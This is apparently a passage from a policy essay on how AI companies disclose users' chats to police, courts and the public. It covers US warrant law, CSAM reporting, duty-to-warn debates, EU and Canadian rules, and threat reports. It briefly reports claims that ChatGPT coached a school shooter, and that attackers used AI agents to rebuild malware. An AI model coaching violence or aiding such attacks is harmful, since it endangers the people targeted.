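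Federal investigators have so far behaved as if the Act applies. The first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts cites it, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an email warrant. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok.

If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, police could try to get chats with a subpoena, and users would have to rely on the Constitution and the companies' promises. The Act also wouldn't stop companies from volunteering chats to the police. Pervaiz (2026) notes that the same definitions help determine which companies must cooperate with foreign intelligence surveillance, so a court ruling on chatbots could affect that surveillance as well as criminal cases.

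### Does the Constitution protect chats?

The Fourth Amendment normally requires the government to get a warrant before searching something in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. In 1976, the Supreme Court decided that a bank's customer had no such expectation in records he had let the bank keep. Under this "third-party doctrine", anyone who types a secret into a company's chatbot might lose constitutional protection for it.

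The court narrowed the doctrine in 2018, when it ruled that police had needed a warrant for 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The court reasoned that carrying a phone is part of modern life, so the suspect had not really chosen to share the records.

In June 2026, the court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a Virginia credit union robbery had used a geofence warrant, which demands data about phones near a particular place at a particular time. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the court held that getting a phone's location history from a company is a search, and told a lower court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable.

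Justice Kagan's opinion compared the location history to "a personal journal" and to emails that a user regards as his own even when they are on Google's servers. A chat history is more like a journal or email than a list of places is. But Suarez and Mieczkowski caution that *Chatrie* concerns location, and they would rely on *Warshak* to protect what people type.

Another judge was much less sympathetic in February 2026. A defendant named Heppner wanted to stop prosecutors from using documents he had created with Claude, some of which outlined his defence. The judge refused, partly because he thought users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations with a public chatbot, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Rules That a Defendant's Communications With Generative AI* (2026). He was deciding whether the documents were confidential between lawyer and client, not whether police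 need a warrant, and he ruled four months before *Chatrie*.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects chats. In 2026, a panel of privacy lawyers described the question as open, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*. Investigators get warrants anyway, because OpenAI would refuse to hand over chats without them.

### The first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts

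In September 2025, federal agents investigating child exploitation knew a suspect only by his online username. He had told an undercover agent about some harmless conversations with ChatGPT, including one in which he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The agents got a warrant in Maine ordering OpenAI to find the account that had sent this prompt around 18 April and hand over the user's name, login details, IP addresses and session history for that month.

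Commentators disagree about how unusual this warrant was. The Congressional Research Service says it may be the first federal "reverse" warrant for a chatbot, because the agents started with a prompt and wanted to identify who had typed it. Suarez and Mieczkowski call it an ordinary targeted warrant for one suspect. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents were looking for one person and had two prompts so odd that probably nobody else had typed them.

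A warrant for everyone who had asked how to get blood out of a carpet would be far more intrusive, because it would expose thousands of people with innocent reasons for asking, such as a shaving cut. In 2024, a federal appeals court compared geofence warrants to the "general" warrants that the Fourth Amendment forbids, and the same objection would apply here. OpenAI also requires governments to identify an account "unambiguously", so it would have good grounds to refuse.

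Pfefferkorn urges AI companies to refuse such warrants early. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. An AI company that deletes chats promptly or lacks the keys to decrypt them would be in a similar position.

### When a company may volunteer a chat

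If the Act covers chatbots, it forbids a company from giving the content of chats to the government unless an exception applies. Section 2702(b)(8), quoted here from the U.S. Code (2010) and still current, allows disclosure if the company believes in good faith, even mistakenly, that an "emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires it without delay. The company may disclose only communications related to the emergency.

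Congress loosened this exception soon after creating it. The 2001 version required a company to believe "reasonably" that there was "immediate" danger. In 2002, Congress replaced reasonable belief with good faith and dropped "immediate", though the company still had to believe that disclosure could not wait. OpenAI was therefore applying its own policy when it required "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. If its staff had honestly believed that Van Rootselaar might kill someone and that waiting was dangerous, the Act would probably have allowed them to call the police.

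"Any person" includes the user, so the law also allows reports about suicide. Google says it may give information to a government agency in emergencies such as bomb threats, school shootings, kidnappings and suicide prevention. The Act did not require OpenAI to withhold self-harm cases from the police. OpenAI chose not to refer them for privacy reasons.

The Act defines a "governmental entity" as a US federal, state or local body. This may be why OpenAI sent its information about the Brazilian farmer to the FBI instead of directly to the police in Brazil.

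Anthropic's reports to San Francisco police are harder to justify as emergency disclosures when its own analyst doubted the threat. But the Act also allows disclosures needed to protect the company's "rights or property", and Anthropic could argue that a threat to blow up its office qualifies. A company could not use this exception to report a threat against a user's ex-wife, so the law gives companies somewhat more freedom to report threats against themselves. A company might also claim that users consented to disclosure by accepting its terms.

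### Child sexual abuse material

A company that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Under the U.S. Code (2022), the maximum fine for knowingly and wilfully failing to report was $150,000 for the first failure and $300,000 for each later one. Congress raised both limits in 2024.

The same section states that it does not require a company to monitor its users. A company breaks this law if it finds an illegal image and hides it, but not if it never looks for one. A company that searches thoroughly may therefore report far more material than one that doesn't, even if both have the same number of offenders.

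OpenAI chooses to look for child sexual abuse material. According to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company compares uploads with known images and uses a classifier from Thorn, a child protection nonprofit, to find new ones. The company reports and immediately bans users who upload or ask for such material.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. These figures do not show how many people it reported, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image and also counts follow-up reports.

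Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the same six months (Anthropic, 2026). About 84% came from matches with known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Only 193 concerned other dangers, such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. These are the most like a violence referral, because someone has to judge what a user may do next.

### Why Congress did not order companies to search

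The Fourth Amendment limits the government, so it does not stop a private company from searching its own servers. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could reopen the parcel without a warrant, because they would learn almost nothing that the employees had not already seen. Police may repeat a private search without a warrant, but they normally need one to go much further.

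What police may do with a chat can depend on whether a person at the company has read it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without anyone opening the files. A police officer then viewed them without a warrant. A federal appeals court ruled that the officer needed one because his search went further than Google's. Other appeals courts have allowed such viewing after similar matches, because a matching hash, or digital fingerprint, makes it almost certain what the file shows.

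A classifier's score for violence doesn't establish with certainty what a conversation contains. If a reviewer reads a threatening conversation and OpenAI sends it to the police, officers could read that conversation without a warrant under *Jacobsen*. If OpenAI also attached two years of chats that nobody had opened, officers might need a warrant to read those. Human review intrudes on the user's privacy, but it also limits how much the police can read without a warrant.

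A company no longer counts as a private party when it searches on the government's behalf. If a detective asked OpenAI to leave a suspect's account open and forward every new chat, a court would probably treat OpenAI as the detective's agent. The chats might then be inadmissible without a warrant.

The government can turn a company into its agent without ordering it to act. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railways to drug-test some workers. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment still applied because the government had strongly encouraged the tests and wanted access to the results.

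Courts have generally refused to treat online companies as state agents when they scan for child abuse images, because the companies have their own reasons for keeping such images off their services and Congress has not told them to search. If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every chat for threats, defendants would argue that each scan was a government search without a warrant. If the defendants won, courts could exclude evidence from the scans in the cases that the law was meant to help.

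### What the request figures count

OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024. In the first half of 2026, it received 794.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
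| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI provided data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, and 146 of the 224 non-content requests. It provided data for only one of the ten emergency requests and does not explain why it provided none for the other nine. Some may have named a nonexistent account or come from an impostor, since criminals sometimes pose as police to get people's data. OpenAI (2026) requires officers who claim an emergency to explain why they have no time to get legal process.

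Anthropic provided data for both requests for content but for only seven of the 20 non-content requests. It also received seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts. OpenAI reported receiving between 0 and 249 US national security demands in the second half of 2025. It may have received none, or it may have received more of them than requests for content from ordinary investigators.

None of these figures includes referrals, because OpenAI counts only government requests. The more than 200 referrals it made between July and September 2026 belong in a separate count. Anthropic's report also covers only government requests, so it would leave out the threats the company reported to San Francisco police. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* likewise describes an emergency disclosure as something an agency asks for.

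Each year, the Attorney General must tell two committees of Congress how many accounts the Justice Department received data from through voluntary emergency disclosures. The total should include the Florida analyst's account if OpenAI relied on the emergency exception when it reported him to the FBI, which is part of the department. Reports to local police would not be counted.

The Attorney General must also summarise the reasons for disclosure in cases that the department closed without charges. This is the closest US law comes to requiring an error rate for referrals. But the statute does not require a separate figure for each company, and the total includes both cases in which the company contacted investigators first and cases in which investigators asked the company for help.

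### When users find out

All three companies promise to tell users about most government requests, usually before handing over data. They make exceptions in emergencies and when the law forbids telling the user.

| Company | If a court forbids notice | In an emergency | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tells the user after the ban ends | May withhold notice | No separate rule in its policy |
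| Anthropic | Does not tell the user | May withhold notice, including when a child is at risk | Generally sends the agency to the customer first |
| Google | Tells the user after the ban ends | May wait until it learns that the emergency has passed | Tells the organisation's administrator |

Of the three companies, only Google promises to notify users once an emergency is over. Anthropic does not mention notifying users after a court's ban on doing so expires, though it may do so in practice.

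These promises to notify users cover government requests, not reports that a company makes on its own initiative. OpenAI's rule applies when it receives "a demand from a government". The South Korean man who threatened Anthropic could have learned of the report only when police arrived at his door. Telling a suspect in advance would often be dangerous, but a company could tell users a few months after police close the case.

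### Twenty million chats in a copyright suit

The largest known demand for ChatGPT conversations came from newspapers. In the *New York Times* suit, the court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chats. It later scaled back the order, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. In January 2026, the court ordered OpenAI to give the *Times* and other publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered only those that mentioned the publishers' work.

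Users received no notice and had no chance to object, according to Robo Rhythms' *Federal Courts Just Made Your AI Chats Court Evidence*. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles and had no interest in any particular user. Even so, 20 million conversations is far more than governments received in the second half of 2025, when OpenAI gave them content from 84 accounts.

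### Should AI companies have a duty to warn?

American law does not normally hold people liable for failing to warn a stranger about someone else's plans. California's *Tarasoff* ruling made an exception for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person, and most US states now recognise some version of the duty to protect or warn that person, according to Fortune (2026).

California's legislature later limited the duty to serious threats that a patient has communicated. A therapist can avoid liability by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

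In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI denies having any such duty. The case for extending *Tarasoff* is that a company may know about a serious threat when nobody else does, and can act on it with a phone call. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, adds that a duty to protect or warn would clarify the uncertain law on AI companies' liability.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has also made the comparison with therapists. He pointed out that the law protects what people tell their therapists, and suggested that chats with AI might deserve similar protection. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, replied that this protection would not necessarily hold when someone is about to cause harm, according to UW Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). A company that wants the confidentiality therapists have would find it awkward to reject its limits.

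But therapists choose their patients, meet them regularly and have training in judging danger. OpenAI has over a billion users, and its reviewers may see only a few pages of text from any of them. A duty modelled on *Tarasoff* could also miss mass shootings, because it protects identifiable people. The warehouse worker in the earlier example never named anyone, so a court might find that OpenAI had nobody in particular to warn.

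Lawmakers would also have to decide when the duty begins. If it began when an employee recognised the danger, a company could reduce its legal risk by having employees read less. If it began when the company should have recognised the danger, companies would have to scan chats and hire enough people to read the results. That would prevent deliberate ignorance, but small companies might struggle to afford it. Defendants could also argue that the government had made the companies its agents.

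A duty to warn would also make companies more likely to over-report. Federal law already protects them from lawsuits over disclosures that the Stored Communications Act authorises. If a company could lose millions for staying silent but nothing for a mistaken report made in good faith, a cautious lawyer would tell it to report every doubtful case. Lawmakers could offset this by requiring a person to review each case first and by protecting companies that record a sensible reason for not reporting.

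These problems are good reasons to limit the duty, but not to reject it. The case for liability is strongest when trained staff have read a conversation, concluded that the user may kill somebody and done nothing. A duty limited to such cases would not require any new scanning. It should also apply to threats against a group or a place, such as a school.

### Europe already requires some reports

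Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen. The hosting service must also provide all the relevant information it has. Like the US law on child abuse images, the Act does not impose a general duty to monitor users.

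Suspicion is a lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". If the warehouse worker lived in Lyon, a reviewer who suspected him of planning an attack might have to report him even without the message about his dog. Article 18 would not normally cover a user who wrote only about suicide, because it concerns crimes.

It is unclear whether Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to private conversations with a chatbot. The Act defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. ChatGPT stores users' prompts and lets them return to old chats, but people mainly use it to get answers. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* cites the Act as its legal basis, so the company accepts that at least part of its service is covered. Anthropic says that only "certain features" of Claude.ai are. A chat that a user publishes through a link looks more like hosted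 content than a private one does.

This uncertainty matters because companies that break the Act can face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. A regulator or court could settle it by deciding whether saving a user's chat history counts as hosting.

### Bills in Canada and the United States

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly" and require them to have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). A protocol could range from showing a helpline number to calling the police, so much depends on the detailed rules. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, made a similar point about the bill as a whole. Kevin Leyton-Brown,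 a computer scientist, wants the bill to do more about chatbots that flatter their users, Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*.

Other experts warned that loopholes and a slow start could weaken the law, according to Al Bilad's *كندا تسعى لتقييد روبوتات الدردشة بعد حادث إطلاق نار مميت في مدرسة* (2026).

In September, after news reports that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34, which was still a proposal at the end of September, or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to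 address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

US lawmakers have focused on children and on how chatbots respond to people in crisis. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol must include referring them to a crisis service, but the law does not require companies to notify the police.

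Another California bill, AB 1988, proposes "crisis interruption pauses" in conversations with companion chatbots. It was before the Assembly's privacy committee in April (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988 (Pellerin)*, 2026). A pause might stop a chatbot from making a crisis worse, but it would not alert anyone else to the danger.

Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026. The bill would set federal rules for chatbot companies on child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Curtis presented it as protection against harmful content, emotional dependence and misuse of children's data, which are different problems from a user planning to hurt someone else.

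McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to get state rules written to exempt some of their key products. For example, a law limited to "companion" chatbots might not cover a general assistant, even if a teenager uses it as a companion.

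## When do findings from user conversations reach the press and the public?

The public learns about users' conversations in three main ways. AI companies publish threat reports, which describe accounts they banned for misuse and often what their users asked the AI to do. Companies, police and courts also release information after a crime. Finally, company insiders leak information to reporters.

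### How a threat report is made

A threat report starts with an investigation of one account or a small group. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, cases come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators read the activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts. Anthropic uses the findings to improve its classifiers. "When relevant", it also shares the findings with governments, partners and the public.

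Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case that began when OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform. Anthropic's investigators found someone asking Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets about Kenyan politics, written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. They removed the account and built software to detect similar behaviour. A company may therefore start reading a user's chats because of a competitor's tip.

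Anthropic also sends other companies "indicators", such as web addresses and account names, to search for on their own systems. After an Iran-linked user had Claude compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces, Anthropic passed intelligence to government authorities. The public may hear about a case much later. The September report, for example, covers activity that Anthropic stopped as early as December 2025.

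### A Chinese official's progress reports

On 25 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. She had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan included accusing her of far-right leanings and sending politicians complaints from invented foreign residents.

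ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report that was clearly about the same campaign. OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

The user also had ChatGPT edit regular reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. One report claimed that 300 people worked on the operations in a single province. Another described operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI concluded that the wider effort employed at least hundreds of people and used thousands of fake accounts.

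Investigators then searched the internet for the activity the user had described. They found the campaign's hashtag against Takaichi and a YouTube channel, created in late October, whose most popular video had four views. The user had also mentioned a website, called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", that published dissidents' personal information. That phrase appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied to a Chinese influence network in 2024.

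These matches are good evidence that the user knew about real operations, but they don't confirm the numbers, which someone writing a progress report for superiors has a reason to exaggerate. Some of the figures were unflattering, though. The user recorded that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments. The user is the only source for the story about the immigration officials, and OpenAI acknowledges that it "cannot prove or disprove" all the claims.

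OpenAI quoted little beyond a few names and short phrases from what the user typed, and paraphrased most of the rest. Paraphrasing reveals less of the conversations, but readers can't judge whether the paraphrases are fair. For the scam cases in the same report, OpenAI reproduced documents that scammers had shared with ChatGPT or created with it, after blacking out some details.

Lyngaas reports in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that, according to OpenAI, the official used ChatGPT "like a diary". The Florida woman who threatened a sheriff's office also compared her use of AI to a diary. Neither seems to have expected a human reader. But the public has a much stronger reason to know what the official wrote, because it recorded a government's secret work against its critics.

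### Who gets named

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) names the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that claimed to be based in Israel. Users in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting it. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. The site had credited one, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science.

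OpenAI did not name the people who ran the accounts. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but said it couldn't determine their relationship to the Russian operators. Leaving the people in Israel unnamed was sensible, because they may not have known who was promoting the institute.

| Report | Named | Not named | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
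|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026, on China | Takaichi and several dissidents | The user | Hashtags, fake profiles and websites | What the user typed and the link to Chinese police |
| OpenAI, August 2026, on Russia | The institute and academics whose work or identity it misused | The operators | Copied articles and their originals | That the operators were in Russia |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Companies, state bodies and some online aliases | Most users, whom it describes by role | Fake news sites and published posts | What users typed and many of the links to governments |

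None of the case studies in the table depends on a published rule about when the company may name or quote a user. Both companies usually name organisations and leave individuals anonymous. Anonymity limits the harm if investigators have misread someone's chats, but the user can't easily challenge the account in public without revealing who they are.

A job title can identify someone almost as well as a name. Anthropic describes one user as a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state-media outlet. Few people can have held that job, so a reader could probably find the name quickly. The Chinese official's superiors may also recognise the progress reports and punish whoever pasted them into an American chatbot.

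OpenAI's February report names the official's victims but not the official. Most of the victims were already public figures, and readers need their names to check the evidence. But OpenAI also reproduced some of the insulting memes about them, giving many of those memes a larger audience than they had reached on their own.

### Warning targets and helping defenders

Anthropic found that a Claude subscriber had helped build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks, and its functions included flagging people who used encryption. It ran on local AI models, so it could continue operating after Anthropic closed the account. Journalists and opposition figures in Mali can now take the platform into account when they decide how to communicate.

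Public reports don't warn everyone at risk. Anthropic describes a police academy student in China who used Claude to single out ten private citizens for what the security services call "control". It doesn't publish their names, which protects their privacy but means they can't learn from the report that they were singled out. They would need a private warning, but contacting them could put them in danger.

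For people who defend computer networks, the strongest reason to publish is that only AI companies can see how attackers use their models. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* argues that security teams who dismiss AI companies' threat reports as hype may miss useful evidence. For example, Anthropic described suspected Russian spies who used AI agents to rebuild their malware whenever security software detected it. Defenders who rely on recognising known files need to know that attackers can now change those files this quickly.

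Companies can share some lessons with defenders without describing anyone's chats in detail. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year and classified their techniques. It published some of the results in an annual report by the telecommunications company Verizon. A summary like this can show which methods are spreading, but it is too general to alert a particular dissident to a particular campaign.

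### Publicity, selection and the user's side

People message a chatbot to get answers, not to appear in a company's publication. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses contextual integrity, a theory that judges a transfer of information by the norms of the setting it came from. If the recipient or the purpose changes, the transfer needs a new justification. The paper applies this to police referrals, but the same reasoning works for the threat reports that companies publish. Evidence of a scam justifies banning the scammer, but a company needs a further reason to describe the scammer's chats publicly.

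Journalists also tend to repeat details that make good anecdotes. For example, OpenAI disclosed that a few users in Cambodia had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer". This detail helped show what the network was and where it operated, but some workers in Cambodia's scam compounds are trafficking victims.

Threat reports can also make the company's product look good. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes OpenAI's principal investigator, who discussed the February report with journalists. Bloomberg Law's headline, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), omits that the Chinese official involved also used ChatGPT to edit reports on campaigns against dissidents.

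Anthropic faced a harsher version of this criticism in November 2025, after it reported what it called the first cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The Stack quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun worked at Meta, which released open models, so he also had a stake in the debate. Another critic complained that Anthropic had advertised its AI's abilities while giving defenders little they could use. The September 2026 report addresses part of that complaint by listing web addresses, malware names and other technical clues.

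A company's choice of what to report can serve its interests even when the findings are accurate. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese network that campaigned against US data centres, which OpenAI needs to run its models. Days earlier, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported that pro-AI groups were blaming foreign actors for stoking opposition to the data centres. Critics replied that the industry was using China to distract from well-documented local objections.

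OpenAI said the campaign's impact appeared limited, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). OpenAI did not claim that China had created the opposition. Gizmodo quoted OpenAI's finding of "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". But someone who wants to discredit a neighbour worried about electricity bills can cite the report and leave out that finding.

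The companies also decide which governments to expose. Anthropic's September report covers operations it links to Russia, China, Iran, Mali and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates are a close US partner, but the United States itself is not among the places of origin listed for the influence, surveillance and weapons cases. American agencies may not have misused Claude in these ways, or Anthropic may have missed such misuse or chosen not to publish it. Outsiders can't tell which, particularly since Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

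Newspapers normally ask the people they accuse for comment. Anthropic named LKM Company, a French advertising agency, as the operator of about 70 fake news sites, but its account includes no reply from the agency. Asking a spy for comment before publication could give them time to destroy evidence, though this is less of a concern once investigators have saved the evidence and closed the accounts. A company could at least invite the organisations it names to respond, and publish any replies beside the report.

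### What comes out after a crime

After an attack, a company may have to explain what it knew, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge. The company can choose figures that favour it, such as how many requests ChatGPT refused, and if the user has died, they cannot dispute what the company says.

Courts can force a company to release more than it would choose to, as the judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits did. But full conversations can reveal the private lives of people who had nothing to do with a crime. Cheon and colleagues point out that a chat contains information about the people a user mentions as well as the user. A court can reduce this harm by removing the names of relatives and classmates before releasing a transcript.

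Chats can also become public when nobody has committed a crime. The *San Francisco Standard*, for example, used police records to report on threats typed to Claude. One man, who said he had been joking about Anthropic's chief executive, got a chance to reply only because a reporter contacted him. Threat reports seldom include replies from the people they describe.

A company can often answer the most urgent public questions without quoting the chats. It could publish when the conversation was flagged, when someone read it, the level of staff who made the decision, and the rule they applied. This would show whether the company missed a warning or judged it harmless, without revealing what the user said about their family or health.

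### What the public knows only from leaks

Companies have little reason to publicise their own mistakes in safety review, and their threat reports mostly describe accounts they caught. The public learned from *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI employees had wanted to call the police months before Tumbler Ridge. Leaked documents revealed the scale of Project Lily. A former reviewer described a team too small to keep up with disturbing chats.

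A leak may be biased or incomplete because the source is angry with a manager or knows only part of a case, and the company may be unable to correct the story without revealing more about a user. Leaks can also spread the private material they are meant to protect. Cox saw some users' prompts while investigating Project Lily, so another stranger had read them. A reviewer can often describe the decision to show a reporter that a policy failed, without handing over the conversation.

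Employees may also fear for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly before 1 October 2026. It told CBS News that it did so because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story to *The Information* and said they had acted within the company's norms. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator.

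OpenAI replied that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns (KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026)). It gave no details, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The dispute was not about user chats, but the researchers say their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak, and a safety reviewer could easily become more cautious for the same reason.

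### When a reviewer disagrees with a decision not to report

If a reviewer believes that a user will attack someone on Friday, and her manager closes the case on Wednesday, she can ask more senior staff to reconsider. The dismissed researchers addressed their letter to three OpenAI bodies that they said were responsible for overseeing safety, including its Safety and Security Committee. Such a committee might change the rules for future cases, but it is unlikely to meet before Friday.

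A company could instead keep a senior reviewer on call who had no part in the original decision and must answer an appeal within an hour. Appeals would lead to some more mistaken police visits, because the most worried reviewer is not always right. But the on-call reviewer could also reject weak cases, and the company would have a record of the disagreement.

If the appeal fails, she might consider calling the police herself. The Stored Communications Act's emergency exception applies to a "provider", and it is unclear whether the exception would protect an employee who acts against her company's decision. She could also be fired for breaching confidentiality.

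Whistleblower law may not help much either. California protects employees who tell a government agency about conduct they reasonably believe breaks the law, but a company's decision to stay silent about a planned murder may be legal. A newer California law, SB 53, protects certain staff at AI companies who report catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a threat by one gunman would rarely qualify.

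The reviewer would have a better argument if the company had broken a public promise. If OpenAI's managers routinely closed cases that met the company's published standard for notifying the police, she could complain to the FTC that it was deceiving the public, and California's protection might then apply. In the EU, she could cite Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, if it covers private chats.

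A regulator would probably take months to act, and a newspaper would need time to check her story. Either might lead the company to change its policy, but probably too late to help the person in danger on Friday.

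## How do these practices compare with social media, and who checks them?

Social media companies have spent about twenty years working out how to police what users post. They publish their rules, most let users appeal, and European law now requires much of this. AI companies have copied some of these practices, but others are hard to copy because a conversation with a chatbot differs from a post.

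### What social media companies do

For years, Facebook gave its moderators detailed rules that users could not read. It released them in April 2018, about a year after a newspaper published leaked excerpts. The other large platforms publish rules too.

Social media moderators get their cases from software and from user reports. Meta moved further towards relying on users in January 2025, when it announced that its software would focus on severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and that it would wait for someone to report milder ones.

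Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must normally give the user its reasons and disclose whether software made the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform cannot leave the complaint to software alone. A user who loses can go to a certified dispute body outside the company, whose rulings do not bind the platform.

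Meta also has an Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that it set up in 2020 and funds through a trust. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on particular posts and accounts but can reject its policy advice. In its best-known case, the Board reviewed Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. It agreed with the decision to suspend him but found nothing in the company's rules that allowed an indefinite penalty. Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

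Meta and TikTok each tell users that the company may contact the police about a credible threat to someone's life. On suicide, Facebook has gone further than OpenAI. In 2017 it began using software to find posts by suicidal users. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that this had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people. That is about 67 a week, more than four times the rate at which OpenAI referred users over violence in the third quarter of 2026.

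Companies also share hashes of known abuse images and terrorist videos, so that one company can recognise a file that another has already removed. In 2019, a terrorist livestreamed his murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. The attack also led governments and technology companies to form the Christchurch Call, according to Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*

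Large social media platforms regularly publish enforcement figures. Meta reports how much content it removed, how much of that its software found before anyone complained, and how much it restored after appeals.

### Injuries to moderators

In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who blamed the work for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. The settlement covered more than 10,000 people. In Kenya, a psychiatrist later diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, and most of the cases were severe. Those moderators were suing Meta and its contractor, and people with symptoms are more likely to sue, so PTSD is presumably less common among moderators as a whole.

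Reading text can harm workers too. Before ChatGPT's launch, workers in Kenya labelled written descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a safety filter. One worker described recurring visions of a scene he had read. The workers took home about $2 an hour or less.

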